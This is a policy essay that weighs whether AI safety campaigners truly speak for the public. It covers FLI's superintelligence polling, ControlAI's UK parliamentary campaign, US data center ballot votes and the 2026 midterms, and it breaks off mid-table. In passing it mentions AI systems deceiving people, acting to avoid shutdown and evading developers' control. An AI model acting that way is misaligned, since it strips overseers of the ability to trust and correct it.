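The institute also emphasizes that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on what AI can already do, and 72% of the high scorers were in the 64% group, compared with 49% of the low scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. This favored people who had followed the safety debate, and they were more likely to be worried already. When respondents rated their own knowledge, the pattern reversed. Those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge made up 36% of the people most willing to let superhuman AI go ahead, while most of the 64% group claimed only basic knowledge or none. Both sides could say that informed people agree with them.

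The Future of Life Institute found in the survey "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to "advance cautiously and responsibly". This conclusion is milder than the demand the institute released three days later. "Mandate" is too strong a word for a poll result, but the rest of the conclusion fits the answers well, and people who oppose a prohibition could endorse it too.

### Slow it, pause it or ban it

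Slowing AI means it keeps improving, but at a lower rate. A pause stops the work for a set time or until something happens. A prohibition makes the work illegal, with or without a way to end the ban. Campaigners often add together the supporters of all three, which produces a large total.

Polls give a different picture when they separate slowing AI development from stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, reports as its headline finding that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it." It also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Many people therefore share something like the activists' central fear but don't want their most drastic remedy. If slowing was more popular than stopping, as the headline implies, then most of the people in any combined "slow or stop" total want AI development to continue.

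A poll from an AI safety group supports the same conclusion. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices between policies for advanced AI, most of which set each option against its strongest objection. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban, and that they chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever these were on offer. The institute has an interest in this result because it campaigned for such standards in California, and the sample came from opt-in panels. But forced choices are a better test than FLI's list of approaches, because respondents had to give up one policy to get another.

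Other polls show that much of the support for slowing AI is support for something else. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted speed even if it meant fewer rules. The 80% would accept slower development for the sake of safety, but they may not want it for its own sake. The web version of Public Citizen's polling memo lists an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down and 76% felt that people needed to keep up with it. At least 42% must have agreed with both. Some of them may have been resigned to AI, but it would be odd to count them as prohibitionists.

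Public Citizen nonetheless tells lawmakers that voters support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI", and FLI put both "regulation" and "prohibition" in the title of its poll summary. The phrase is accurate if enough people want regulation, even if nobody wants prohibition, but a legislator in a hurry will probably remember "prohibition".

People who want AI slowed can't simply be counted as supporters of a ban. Suppose 20% of voters want AI stopped, 50% want it slowed, and 30% like the current pace or want to go faster. Then 70% want it slowed or stopped. But in a vote between slowing and stopping, the 30% would presumably side with slowing, and stopping would lose by 80 to 20. In a vote between stopping and the current pace, stopping would win only if more than three in five of the people who want AI slowed preferred stopping it to keeping the current pace. A poll that records only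 people's first choices doesn't measure that preference.

Still, the CBS headline doesn't refute FLI, because CBS asked about AI and the statement concerns only superintelligence. Someone could consistently want chatbots and medical AI developed more slowly and superintelligence prohibited. FLI itself says that it wants controllable AI tools to continue. In its poll, 30% of people rejected superhuman AI forever and 17% rejected expert-level AI forever, so people do seem to distinguish between kinds of AI.

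Whether that combination is possible depends on how close the two kinds of AI are. Respondents read that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only weeks, but few thought it would happen quickly. Those who wanted to hold back superhuman AI may therefore have imagined a ban that allowed everything short of it. If FLI is right about the speed, a ban would have to take effect earlier, on systems that people are less eager to give up. They might accept that loss if someone explained it to them, but FLI's poll did not measure whether they would.

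### Is a conditional prohibition a way of slowing down?

Supporters of the statement can object that all of this treats slowing and prohibiting as opposites. The prohibition they want would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public approved. If that took five years, the law would have delayed superintelligence by five years, which is what people who want slower development are asking for. Similarly, a company may not sell a new drug until it has passed its trials, and this is not usually called a ban on medicine. About three quarters of respondents in FLI's poll wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release.

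This is a good reply, and many of the 34% probably think of their own answer this way. But drug laws mostly restrict sales, while the statement would forbid development. A drug company can make and test a new compound under supervision to prove it is safe. If nobody may develop superintelligence, scientists would have to reach their consensus through theory or by studying weaker systems. They might manage it, though some would always say that superintelligence could behave differently.

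A drug regulator also works to a published standard and eventually gives an answer. But nobody has defined a "broad scientific consensus" about superintelligence, and scientists who disagree today about whether it threatens humanity may still disagree in fifty years. The prohibition is a delay if the conditions take five years to meet, but if no one can ever meet them, it is permanent, and the people who asked for slower development will have helped to stop development altogether.

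So FLI can find out how many people want AI slowed only if it tells them how long the prohibition might last. A pollster could explain the two conditions for lifting it, say that meeting them might take decades or prove impossible, and ask people to choose between the prohibition, mandatory safety standards, and a pause with a fixed end. Some of the 34% would probably still choose the prohibition because they would rather wait forever than take the risk. The others would turn out to have wanted a safety test that companies could pass.

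## The British campaign to win over members of Parliament

In Britain, ControlAI has sought support from politicians, many of them elected, whereas the people who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence were self-selected. It began contacting members of Parliament in late 2024, with about three staff assigned to the effort and no existing contacts there. By May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had backed its statement.

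These figures come from lgonza and a co-author, who compared the campaign with eight other British ones and judged it among the fastest and cheapest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped found, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

An adviser from ControlAI writes to a politician the group has never met, offers a briefing on the risk of extinction, and asks for a signature. The group then encourages supporters to speak publicly and to act in Parliament. ControlAI reports that, after more than 160 meetings, about half of the politicians who weren't already supporters had signed.

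### What the politicians signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* points out that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises specialized AI for science and medicine but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security." It urges Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems." It doesn't mention public opinion or a ban.

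ControlAI itself wants a ban on superintelligence. Constituents who write to their MPs through its online tool ask for legislation to impose one, which goes further than the statement. The group has also had lawyers draft a full bill, which it presented to the prime minister's office and offers to any politician willing to introduce it.

Not all 125 should therefore be counted as supporters of a ban. A better measure came in September 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who backs the campaign, introduced a bill to outlaw developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill in a letter published by ControlAI. In May, 93 of the 125 signatories sat at Westminster. The two lists may not contain the same people, but the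 explicit ban attracted about three quarters as many Westminster names, a smaller drop than the polls on slowing and stopping AI might suggest.

The supporters' aims differ too. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the push for the government to recognize superintelligence as a security threat. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would also mean "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. Some of ControlAI's supporters presumably want Britain to build less AI.

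### What an elected supporter adds

MPs pass the two formal tests that campaign groups fail, because voters elected them and can remove them. They also have to defend their proposals in public. In March 2026 Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. Unlike a private briefing, the amendment was public, so anyone could read it and object.

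Most of the 125 do not meet those tests. About half of the 93 at Westminster were peers, whom voters can neither elect nor remove. The other 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which cannot vote on a Westminster bill. That leaves about 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. Nearly all of them won their seats in July 2024, before the campaign began, so their voters did not choose them for their views on superintelligence.

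But Labour's 2024 manifesto did promise binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI. Rubenstein had fewer doubts about campaigners who hold officials to their promises. By that reasoning, ControlAI is justified in asking the government to regulate. The manifesto did not promise to ban superintelligence, so the argument doesn't extend to Sobel's bill.

MPs are also the audience for ControlAI's claims rather than its constituency. The group says on its website that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks, so an MP who signs after one briefing may have learned about both the danger and the state of public opinion from ControlAI. The group offered both from early on. BGR reported that its first statement, with 16 lawmakers' names, came out alongside a YouGov poll in February 2025. If ControlAI later told a minister that elected representatives shared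 the public's alarm, it would partly be citing its own briefings. Salkin would say that an MP who believes ControlAI speaks for the public gives the group influence but does not authorize it to speak for the public.

Her signature can still be proper. MPs are supposed to use their judgment, and one who finds the evidence of danger convincing may act on it before her constituents have heard of the issue and answer to them later. But her support is then an endorsement of the policy, and ControlAI's polling adds nothing to its value.

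ControlAI's defenders can also reply that politicians hear far more from the AI industry. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. The two acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers rather than ministers. The imbalance is a good reason for politicians to hear from the industry's critics, but it doesn't show that any particular critic speaks for the public.

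PauseAI UK has used parliamentarians' names differently. In August 2025 it published an open letter in which 60 of them accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without details of its safety testing. DeepMind could dispute the charge, but its truth did not depend on public opinion. The group's protests, however, do depend on turnout, and even the largest, in London in February 2026, was small.

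### Letters from constituents

Letters seem to offer evidence from constituents, which the briefings lack. ControlAI tells visitors to its website that lawmakers back the campaign "in part" because they have received thousands of messages "from people like you".

Emails from subscribers seem to have played a small part in the campaign, which won most of its 125 signatures through briefings. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and its British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. According to lgonza and the co-author, these emails alone won only about five to ten of the signatures.

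A letter, like a signature, is better evidence of acceptance than a poll answer, and it takes more effort. The writer accepts at least ControlAI's demand, and perhaps also its right to press that demand on her behalf. But she found the tool because ControlAI reached her, and ControlAI chose what the letter requests. Even if all 10,000 emails came from different people, the senders would make up only about one in 5,500 British adults. If the emails were spread evenly, each MP would receive about 15 from a constituency of some 70,000 voters.

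So the letters mainly show the reach of the organized minority. They still have some value, since Olson's argument explains why even worried people rarely write, and 15 letters on a subject that nobody used to mention may get an MP's attention. But they can't show whether the silent constituents agree. When Friends of the Earth campaigned for a climate law from 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion in support, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Those letter-writers were still a small minority, though 20 times as many as have written about AI.

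### The polls that ControlAI cites

For the silent constituents, ControlAI relies on a survey of 2,344 adults that YouGov conducted on January 16 and 17, 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* reports these shares in favor:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute | 82% |
| Making that institute a regulator | 74% |
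| Prohibiting AI that could escape its environment | 75% |
| Prohibiting AI that could improve itself | 63% |
| Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |

Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* describes the most popular measure more precisely, as a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. A clear majority also supported a ban, though support was 27 points lower. An older survey by Public First suggests that few Britons want superintelligence, since only 21% thought trying to create it was a good idea.

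ControlAI calls its results a "public mandate" for "surgical, targeted" regulation. The poll shows broad approval of regulation, but many respondents were probably judging proposals they had never considered. In a later survey, 54% of Britons had no opinion of the institute (now called the AI Security Institute), so much of the 74% must have come from people who liked the description of its work.

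The campaign's admirers also give reason to doubt its claim to a "mandate." lgonza and the co-author list "no pre-existing public sentiment on the issue" among the handicaps that ControlAI overcame, yet the group announced its mandate within months of starting. Both could be true if the poll measured latent opinion, meaning what people would come to think. But a forecast of public opinion is weaker than a mandate, and ControlAI could have presented it to MPs as a forecast.

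### What Britons chose in an independent survey

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) is the best check on ControlAI's account. Diffusion, a research organization that Stone directs, produced the study with CPS Insights, and the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropy, funded it. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in November and December 2025 (an effective sample of 2,774 after weighting), and Stone ran five focus groups in April 2026. The study is independent of ControlAI but not neutral, since it advises campaigners on how to win support for regulation.

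Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the web version of the study, gives the results for six subjects. On each subject, respondents chose between two opposing statements that each included a reason.

| Protective choice | Chose it | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI | 78% | 10% | 11% |
| Creators' permission and payment for AI training | 70% | 17% | 14% |
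| Less dependence on American technology | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Tighter limits on children's use of AI | 67% | 23% | 11% |
| No national digital ID | 51% | 35% | 14% |
| No sharing of health records with private companies | 48% | 41% | 11% |

Charts elsewhere in the study show somewhat different margins, though their rough size is clear. For government powers, for example, the lead was 57 points when respondents first answered, not the 68 in the table. In a separate question, 85% wanted strong laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred to trust companies. This is good evidence of public support for the last part of ControlAI's statement, which calls for binding regulation.

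Extinction and a general loss of control to AI were not among the six subjects or the 14 risks that people rated. Stone chose both lists, so the omission doesn't show that the public is unconcerned. Of the 14 risks, fake images and videos worried people most, with 51% extremely concerned. The list also included two catastrophic risks, with 32% extremely concerned that AI might take control of nuclear weapons and 30% that it might create biological weapons. Respondents tended to regard both dangers as frightening but unlikely.

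Stone also played people five short arguments for AI policy. One warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and that people might lose "the ability to step in." It scored 70.4 out of 100 for persuasiveness, behind arguments about copyright (75.4), an independent regulator (72.7) and workers (72.2), and ahead of one about innovation (67.1). After ten seconds, its score was 54, while the others had passed 61.

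Stone calls this "the argument people do not engage with," which seems too harsh for a score of 70. The messages also differed in more than their subject, because the copyright and workers' messages blamed companies for a familiar harm and the warning about losing control did not. The focus groups support Stone's reading better. One participant called such talk "scaremongering" and compared it to fears about computers failing in the year 2000. Another said people could simply "pull the plug out." But Stone took these remarks from a single session, and the five groups had only 48 participants in all.

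The regulator message is the most useful for judging ControlAI. Much like ControlAI, it proposed giving the AI Security Institute legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems, but it justified them by the harm that faulty AI could do to wages, pensions and doctors' appointments. People can evidently want a strong regulator for reasons that have little to do with extinction. If ControlAI told an MP that the 78% who want power to halt risky systems share its fears, it would be substituting its own reasons for theirs.

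Diffusion is open to a similar complaint. Its *UK AI Compass*, a shorter summary, says the country "isn't asking anyone to stop." But none of the six choices was to stop, and ControlAI's poll found 60% in favor of prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. Each organization describes a public that wants roughly what it recommends.

Neither survey suggests that many people put AI first. In Diffusion's survey, the cost of living (29%), immigration (23%) and the National Health Service (17%) led the issues that mattered most to voters, while AI was in the low single digits. MPs would therefore have little to fear at an election whether they ignored the campaign or joined it. However, the people most worried about AI are fairly politically active. Diffusion sorted respondents into six groups by attitude, and in the two most anxious groups about a quarter had contacted their MP in the past year, though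 not necessarily about AI. In the group most optimistic about AI, 45% had taken no political action. MPs who judge public opinion by their inboxes will probably overestimate concern about AI.

### What the government has done

Labour's promise of binding rules also appeared in the 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, but ministers have not introduced an AI bill. The government rejected Sobel's proposal in September 2026 as the wrong approach. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on November 13, but bills backbenchers introduce this way rarely become law without government support.

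The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, went further at the Labour Party's 2026 conference. He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and its copyright law made training large models illegal (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." John Buyers, a lawyer specializing in AI, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position." A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, but copyright law does not ban superintelligence.

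By the end of November, Prime Minister Burnham sounded much more like the campaigners. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that Burnham warned MPs of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI came closer to improving itself without human direction. He promised to use Britain's leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement on human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, but did not announce a law to regulate the most powerful systems.

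The campaign may have contributed to Burnham's change of tone. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before he took over, and more than 70 parliamentarians had written to him about superintelligence. But he had also just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The change is therefore weak evidence that he was responding to the public.

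## Data centers, jobs and the choice of what to campaign on

ControlAI warns politicians about extinction and leaves other AI harms to other groups. Some activists who share its fears think this approach can't win, because most people care more about their jobs, their children and their electricity bills. They want to campaign on those worries instead. In 2026 they had a popular cause to join, as American towns voted against AI data centers.

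Campaigning on data centers and jobs could bring the movement closer to the public it claims to speak for. But campaigners could also win people over on water and power and then count them as supporters of a ban on superintelligence.

### Which harms people put first

How people rank AI harms depends heavily on which ones pollsters list. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report that the British public's top three concerns in 2023 were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service.

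The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize people on AI risk, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI. But respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

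On this kind of question, about as many people say they are concerned about loss of control as about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about it, so activists can truthfully say that most people worry about losing control of AI. The two issues differ when people have to choose between concerns.

In October 2025 the foundation tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Because people had to choose, they could not agree with everything, which is an advantage over most of the polls that activists cite. Jobs did best, children also did well, and existential risk came last.

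According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", and Transformer later made a similar claim. But in the detailed results, the theme came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Last place also doesn't show that people are unworried, because someone who found every message compelling still had to reject one each time. And the theme had only three messages, a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. One unpopular message can hurt a theme's overall result, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health.

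Activists sometimes reply that experts see the danger more clearly than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and asked for their single biggest worry. Malicious use led with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control problems. Allowing only one answer can hide concern about other risks, as in the 2023 poll that let Americans pick only one likely cause of extinction. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers invited took part, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Still, activists who put extinction first can't assume that most AI researchers do too.

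### The case against campaigning on extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to guard against catastrophe, so their disagreement with groups like ControlAI is about tactics. They argue that nearly three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced sustained mobilization. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose amid news reports linking chatbots to suicides.

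The paper offers three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These effects are well known in other settings, but the paper concedes that nobody has directly shown that they affect responses to AI risk.

The claim that extinction messages had not built a mass movement looks right, since PauseAI's largest protest drew 300 people. There is less evidence that other messages would have done better. People in the test chose between sentences on a screen and did not have to sign a petition or call a representative. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, often because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. Worries about jobs had not produced a mass movement by then either, and Olson's argument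 about why people leave campaigning to others also applies to job worries. None of the six themes covered electricity bills or data centers, which brought people to the polls a year later.

The paper recommends that campaigners lead with concerns about jobs, children and relationships, and describe concrete risks rather than appeal to consensus. It also recommends starting with two groups that are unusually likely to take civic action. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated AI users who fear for their own jobs, and "World Guardians" are older, fairly affluent people who worry about society. This is sensible advice for building a campaign, but a movement made up of these groups would not be a cross-section of the public, and its leaders would still need other evidence to claim to speak for everyone else.

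The plan addresses the risk of extinction later. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could then use the same laws against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". They admit that a campaign might stall at age limits for chatbots. To prevent this, they want campaigners to present each everyday harm as "evidence of the need for systemic AI governance".

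The nurse whose children got bad advice from chatbots would probably welcome safety tests, but she never said that her complaint was evidence of a larger problem. A campaigner can try to persuade her that it is, but can't tell a senator that she already thinks so without substituting the campaigner's view for hers.

### Everyday worries as a way in

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, makes a similar case ("normies" are ordinary people outside the movement). It describes a March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, with signs carrying slogans such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH". AI-generated coverage of the event falsely showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", which was probably a more popular message than the real protest's.

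The real protesters were mostly men and nearly all white, but the Seismic Foundation found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a training program for people who make online content about AI safety, is frustrated that the field leaves out people from poorer countries. "Like, how do you know how I feel?" Singh asked.

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, calls worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers "symptoms". McCoy sees the underlying problem as a group of unaccountable investors and executives seeking enormous power, whom extinction activists have been fighting from another angle. McCoy adds that people's focus on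 everyday harms "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

On this view, everyday worries could bring extinction into the debate. Somebody who fears losing her job to AI already objects to companies handing people's roles to machines without asking. The fear that humans will lose control altogether extends that objection. This is plausible, and the fact that 60% worry about loss of control suggests that many people would at least listen. But Transformer concedes that there are no hard numbers showing that a broader movement would make AI laws easier to pass. PauseAI's Australian recruits show that people will join for other reasons, but they don't show that those people later change their minds.

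Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. He thinks that if activists take up everyone's concerns, the resulting laws will leave out extinction risk. He also doubts that crowd-pleasing demands, such as pausing data center construction, make good policy, and fears that a clumsy campaign would make the field lose its credibility as a source of expertise. McCoy answers that Congress will act on AI anyway, and that whichever organized groups take part will shape what it does.

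Leicht fears that the public's priorities will push out those of AI safety activists, but people who join the activists over jobs or data centers also have reason to fear that the activists' priorities will push out their own.

### What residents have against data centers

Residents' objections to data centers are mostly practical. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists demand for water and electricity, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on local grids. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers at almost every door (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). Davis also sees an environmental injustice, because he thinks companies are choosing marginalized and mostly Black communities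 for their sites.

Other objections concern money and power. Matthew Rodriguez, a Texas organizer quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), said rural residents had noticed that the people closing their schools for lack of money were also giving billions to data centers. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a large site, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

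Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, thought voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. He was speaking in a discussion reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

Most of this evidence comes from organizers, advisers and reporters. It doesn't show how many voters held each view, and organizers tend to notice the concerns they expect to hear. But the main reasons these sources describe have little to do with superintelligence.

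### What voters decided

After the elections of November 3, 2026, news outlets reported that data centers had lost 40 of 41 local votes. The figure comes from Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, and Bonatesta (2026) breaks it down in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The count of wins and losses is correct, but the measures varied widely.

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
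|---|---|---|
| Banned data centers entirely | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio |
| Banned some data centers, such as large ones | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Paused development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Added zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Refused permission or terms for particular sites | 6 | Nevada, Ohio |
| Opposed data centers in non-binding votes | 9 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio |
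| Rejected an extra review of industrial projects, the industry's one win | 1 | North Dakota |

Twenty of the 41 measures banned or paused data centers, and nine had no legal force. So Merchant (2026) was wrong to write in *A generative election* that all but one of them had halted, paused or banned data centers. Four of the site decisions came from one small city, Wilmington, Ohio.

The 41 contests are also a poor sample of the country. Ohio and Illinois held 28 of them, and Mahoney reports that more than half began as citizens' initiatives, which usually means opponents had already organized. But polls suggest that opposition is common elsewhere too. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. An October poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on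 new ones.

Voters had also opposed data centers in all six local contests earlier in the year, bringing the total to 46 of 47 contests by mid-November. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists four more votes due in December. Two of them, in Clarksville, Arkansas, were about the bonds that would finance a data center, not whether a company could build it.

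A binding vote is much better evidence than a poll on the issue it covers. Voters in Piqua or Boulder City knew the place in question, and their answer had consequences. But authorizing a rule for their town didn't give anyone the authority to tell Congress what they meant by it.

### Who speaks for the opponents

Several groups have offered to speak for them anyway. In June 2026, Humans First announced a nationwide day of protest and promised grassroots Americans "a voice in the critical debate over policies" (Collins, 2026, *US Conservatives organise 'Nationwide Day of Protest'*). This is an unusually explicit claim to represent others. Opponents of data centers planned protests in at least 125 places for July 18. *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026) calls this the first coordinated national effort of its kind. In August, Humans First began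 a bus tour led by Amy Kremer, a founder of the conservative Tea Party movement. Kremer complained that residents were subsidizing wealthy companies without having a say (Parks, 2026, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*).

Schmad (2026), in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion*, disputed the group's description of itself as a conservative grassroots movement because the group had enlisted Green Party figures and activists aligned with the Democrats. This weakens any claim to speak for conservatives, but it matters less to a claim to speak for opponents of data centers, who come from both parties. The network was not well hidden, since Transformer had already given McCoy's job title as "Head of Left Coalition".

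AI safety groups have a weaker claim to these votes. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) separates people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI from populists on the left and right, and credits the data center results to the populists. In Gage's account, left-wing populists think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. Someone with that view might accept superintelligence under public control. Gage's labels are also an interpretation, since a farmer who votes against a noisy data center nearby needn't belong to any faction.

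Some politicians and campaigners have drawn larger conclusions from the elections. Stanciuc reports that Representative Greg Casar, who is behind the AI pause bill with Bernie Sanders, called the revolt against data centers "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Public First, a political network that wants stronger AI safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Neither remark shows that people were voting on superintelligence, since Casar was making a prediction and Public First was talking about regulation in general.

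Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) sorts the answers to differently worded ballot questions into two columns, "Restrict" and "Allow", so that readers can add them up. Adding them up is reasonable as long as the total is used to describe votes on data centers. If a campaigner relabeled the "Restrict" column "slow down AI", the total would be misleading, because none of the votes were about slowing down AI.

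### Coalition or substitution

On a generous reading, safety activists and residents can form an ordinary political coalition. People often support the same law for different reasons, without converting one another. Transformer describes an imaginary Ohio family in which the father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office job, a teenager uses ChatGPT for unknown purposes, and a daughter talks of leaving college to work in construction. A data center is going up behind the neighborhood school. All of them could want AI companies to be accountable to someone.

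The two sides also share an important objection, that companies are imposing something on people without asking them. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, decided to require voter approval for developments above a certain size, including data centers. The Future of Life Institute applies the same principle to a much larger project when it demands "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence.

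On the less generous reading, activists are counting votes about water and power bills as votes about superintelligence. If a company offered to pay for its own power, recycle its water and quiet its generators, or to build 200 miles away, many residents would be satisfied. The offer would not reassure someone who fears superintelligence, because the computers would still do the same work.

Both readings can be true of the same campaign, depending on what its leaders ask for and how they explain their support. Independent testing before a model's release could serve both aims. Testers could check whether a chatbot encourages a child to harm herself, and whether it could help someone build a weapon or could evade its developers' control. But the law would have to require both kinds of test. California's SB 1047 was about disasters such as mass-casualty attacks, so the nurse would have gained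 little from its tests, even if its supporters were sincere when they cited people like her.

A ban on superintelligence serves only the activists' aim. It would leave today's chatbots in children's bedrooms, and the local data center could keep using as much power as before. If the activists are right about the danger, the ban would also save the nurse's life, so they can say it is in her interest. But they can't say she asked for it when she complained about chatbots or voted against a data center.

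Pausing data center construction serves both residents and AI safety activists, but only for a while. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, describes the passage of a statewide pause in New York that June. A pause gives residents time to secure rules on water and electricity, and it slows growth in the computing power available for AI, which activists want. But residents may want the pause to end once companies cover their own costs, while activists may want it to continue until AI is safe. If activists still cited the residents as supporters after that point, they would be replacing the residents' reasons and priorities with their own.

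A good sign of a real coalition is that safety groups also work for things that help only their partners. Voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers of very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. This does nothing to prevent superintelligence. Residents have some reason to trust safety groups that campaign for rules like it, but groups that join them only when a pause is possible are mostly using the residents.

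They should also be open with both residents and legislators. Sherman was frank with a journalist about his side roads and where they lead, but the people he meets on them need to know too. Before a resident signs a petition about her water supply, a safety group should tell her that it also wants to stop superintelligence. When it takes the petition to a legislator, it should say that she signed because of the water.

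## The 2026 US midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on the same day that towns voted against data centers. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Two days later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced that its movement was winning.

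Votes have consequences, unlike survey answers, so an election looks like a better test of public support than a poll. Even so, FLI's claim holds only if voters cared enough about AI for it to affect their choice, and if a choice between two candidates can reveal that.

### How much voters cared

Polls taken that fall differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in September only 1% named computers or technology. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports two figures in between. The last column of the table gives the same polls' figures for the Iran war.

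| Poll | Who answered | What they did | AI or data centers | Iran war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Adults | Named the top problem in their own words | 1% (computers or technology) | 7% (war in the Middle East) |
| Gallup, October 1–19 | Registered voters | Rated an issue "extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data center construction) | 47% |
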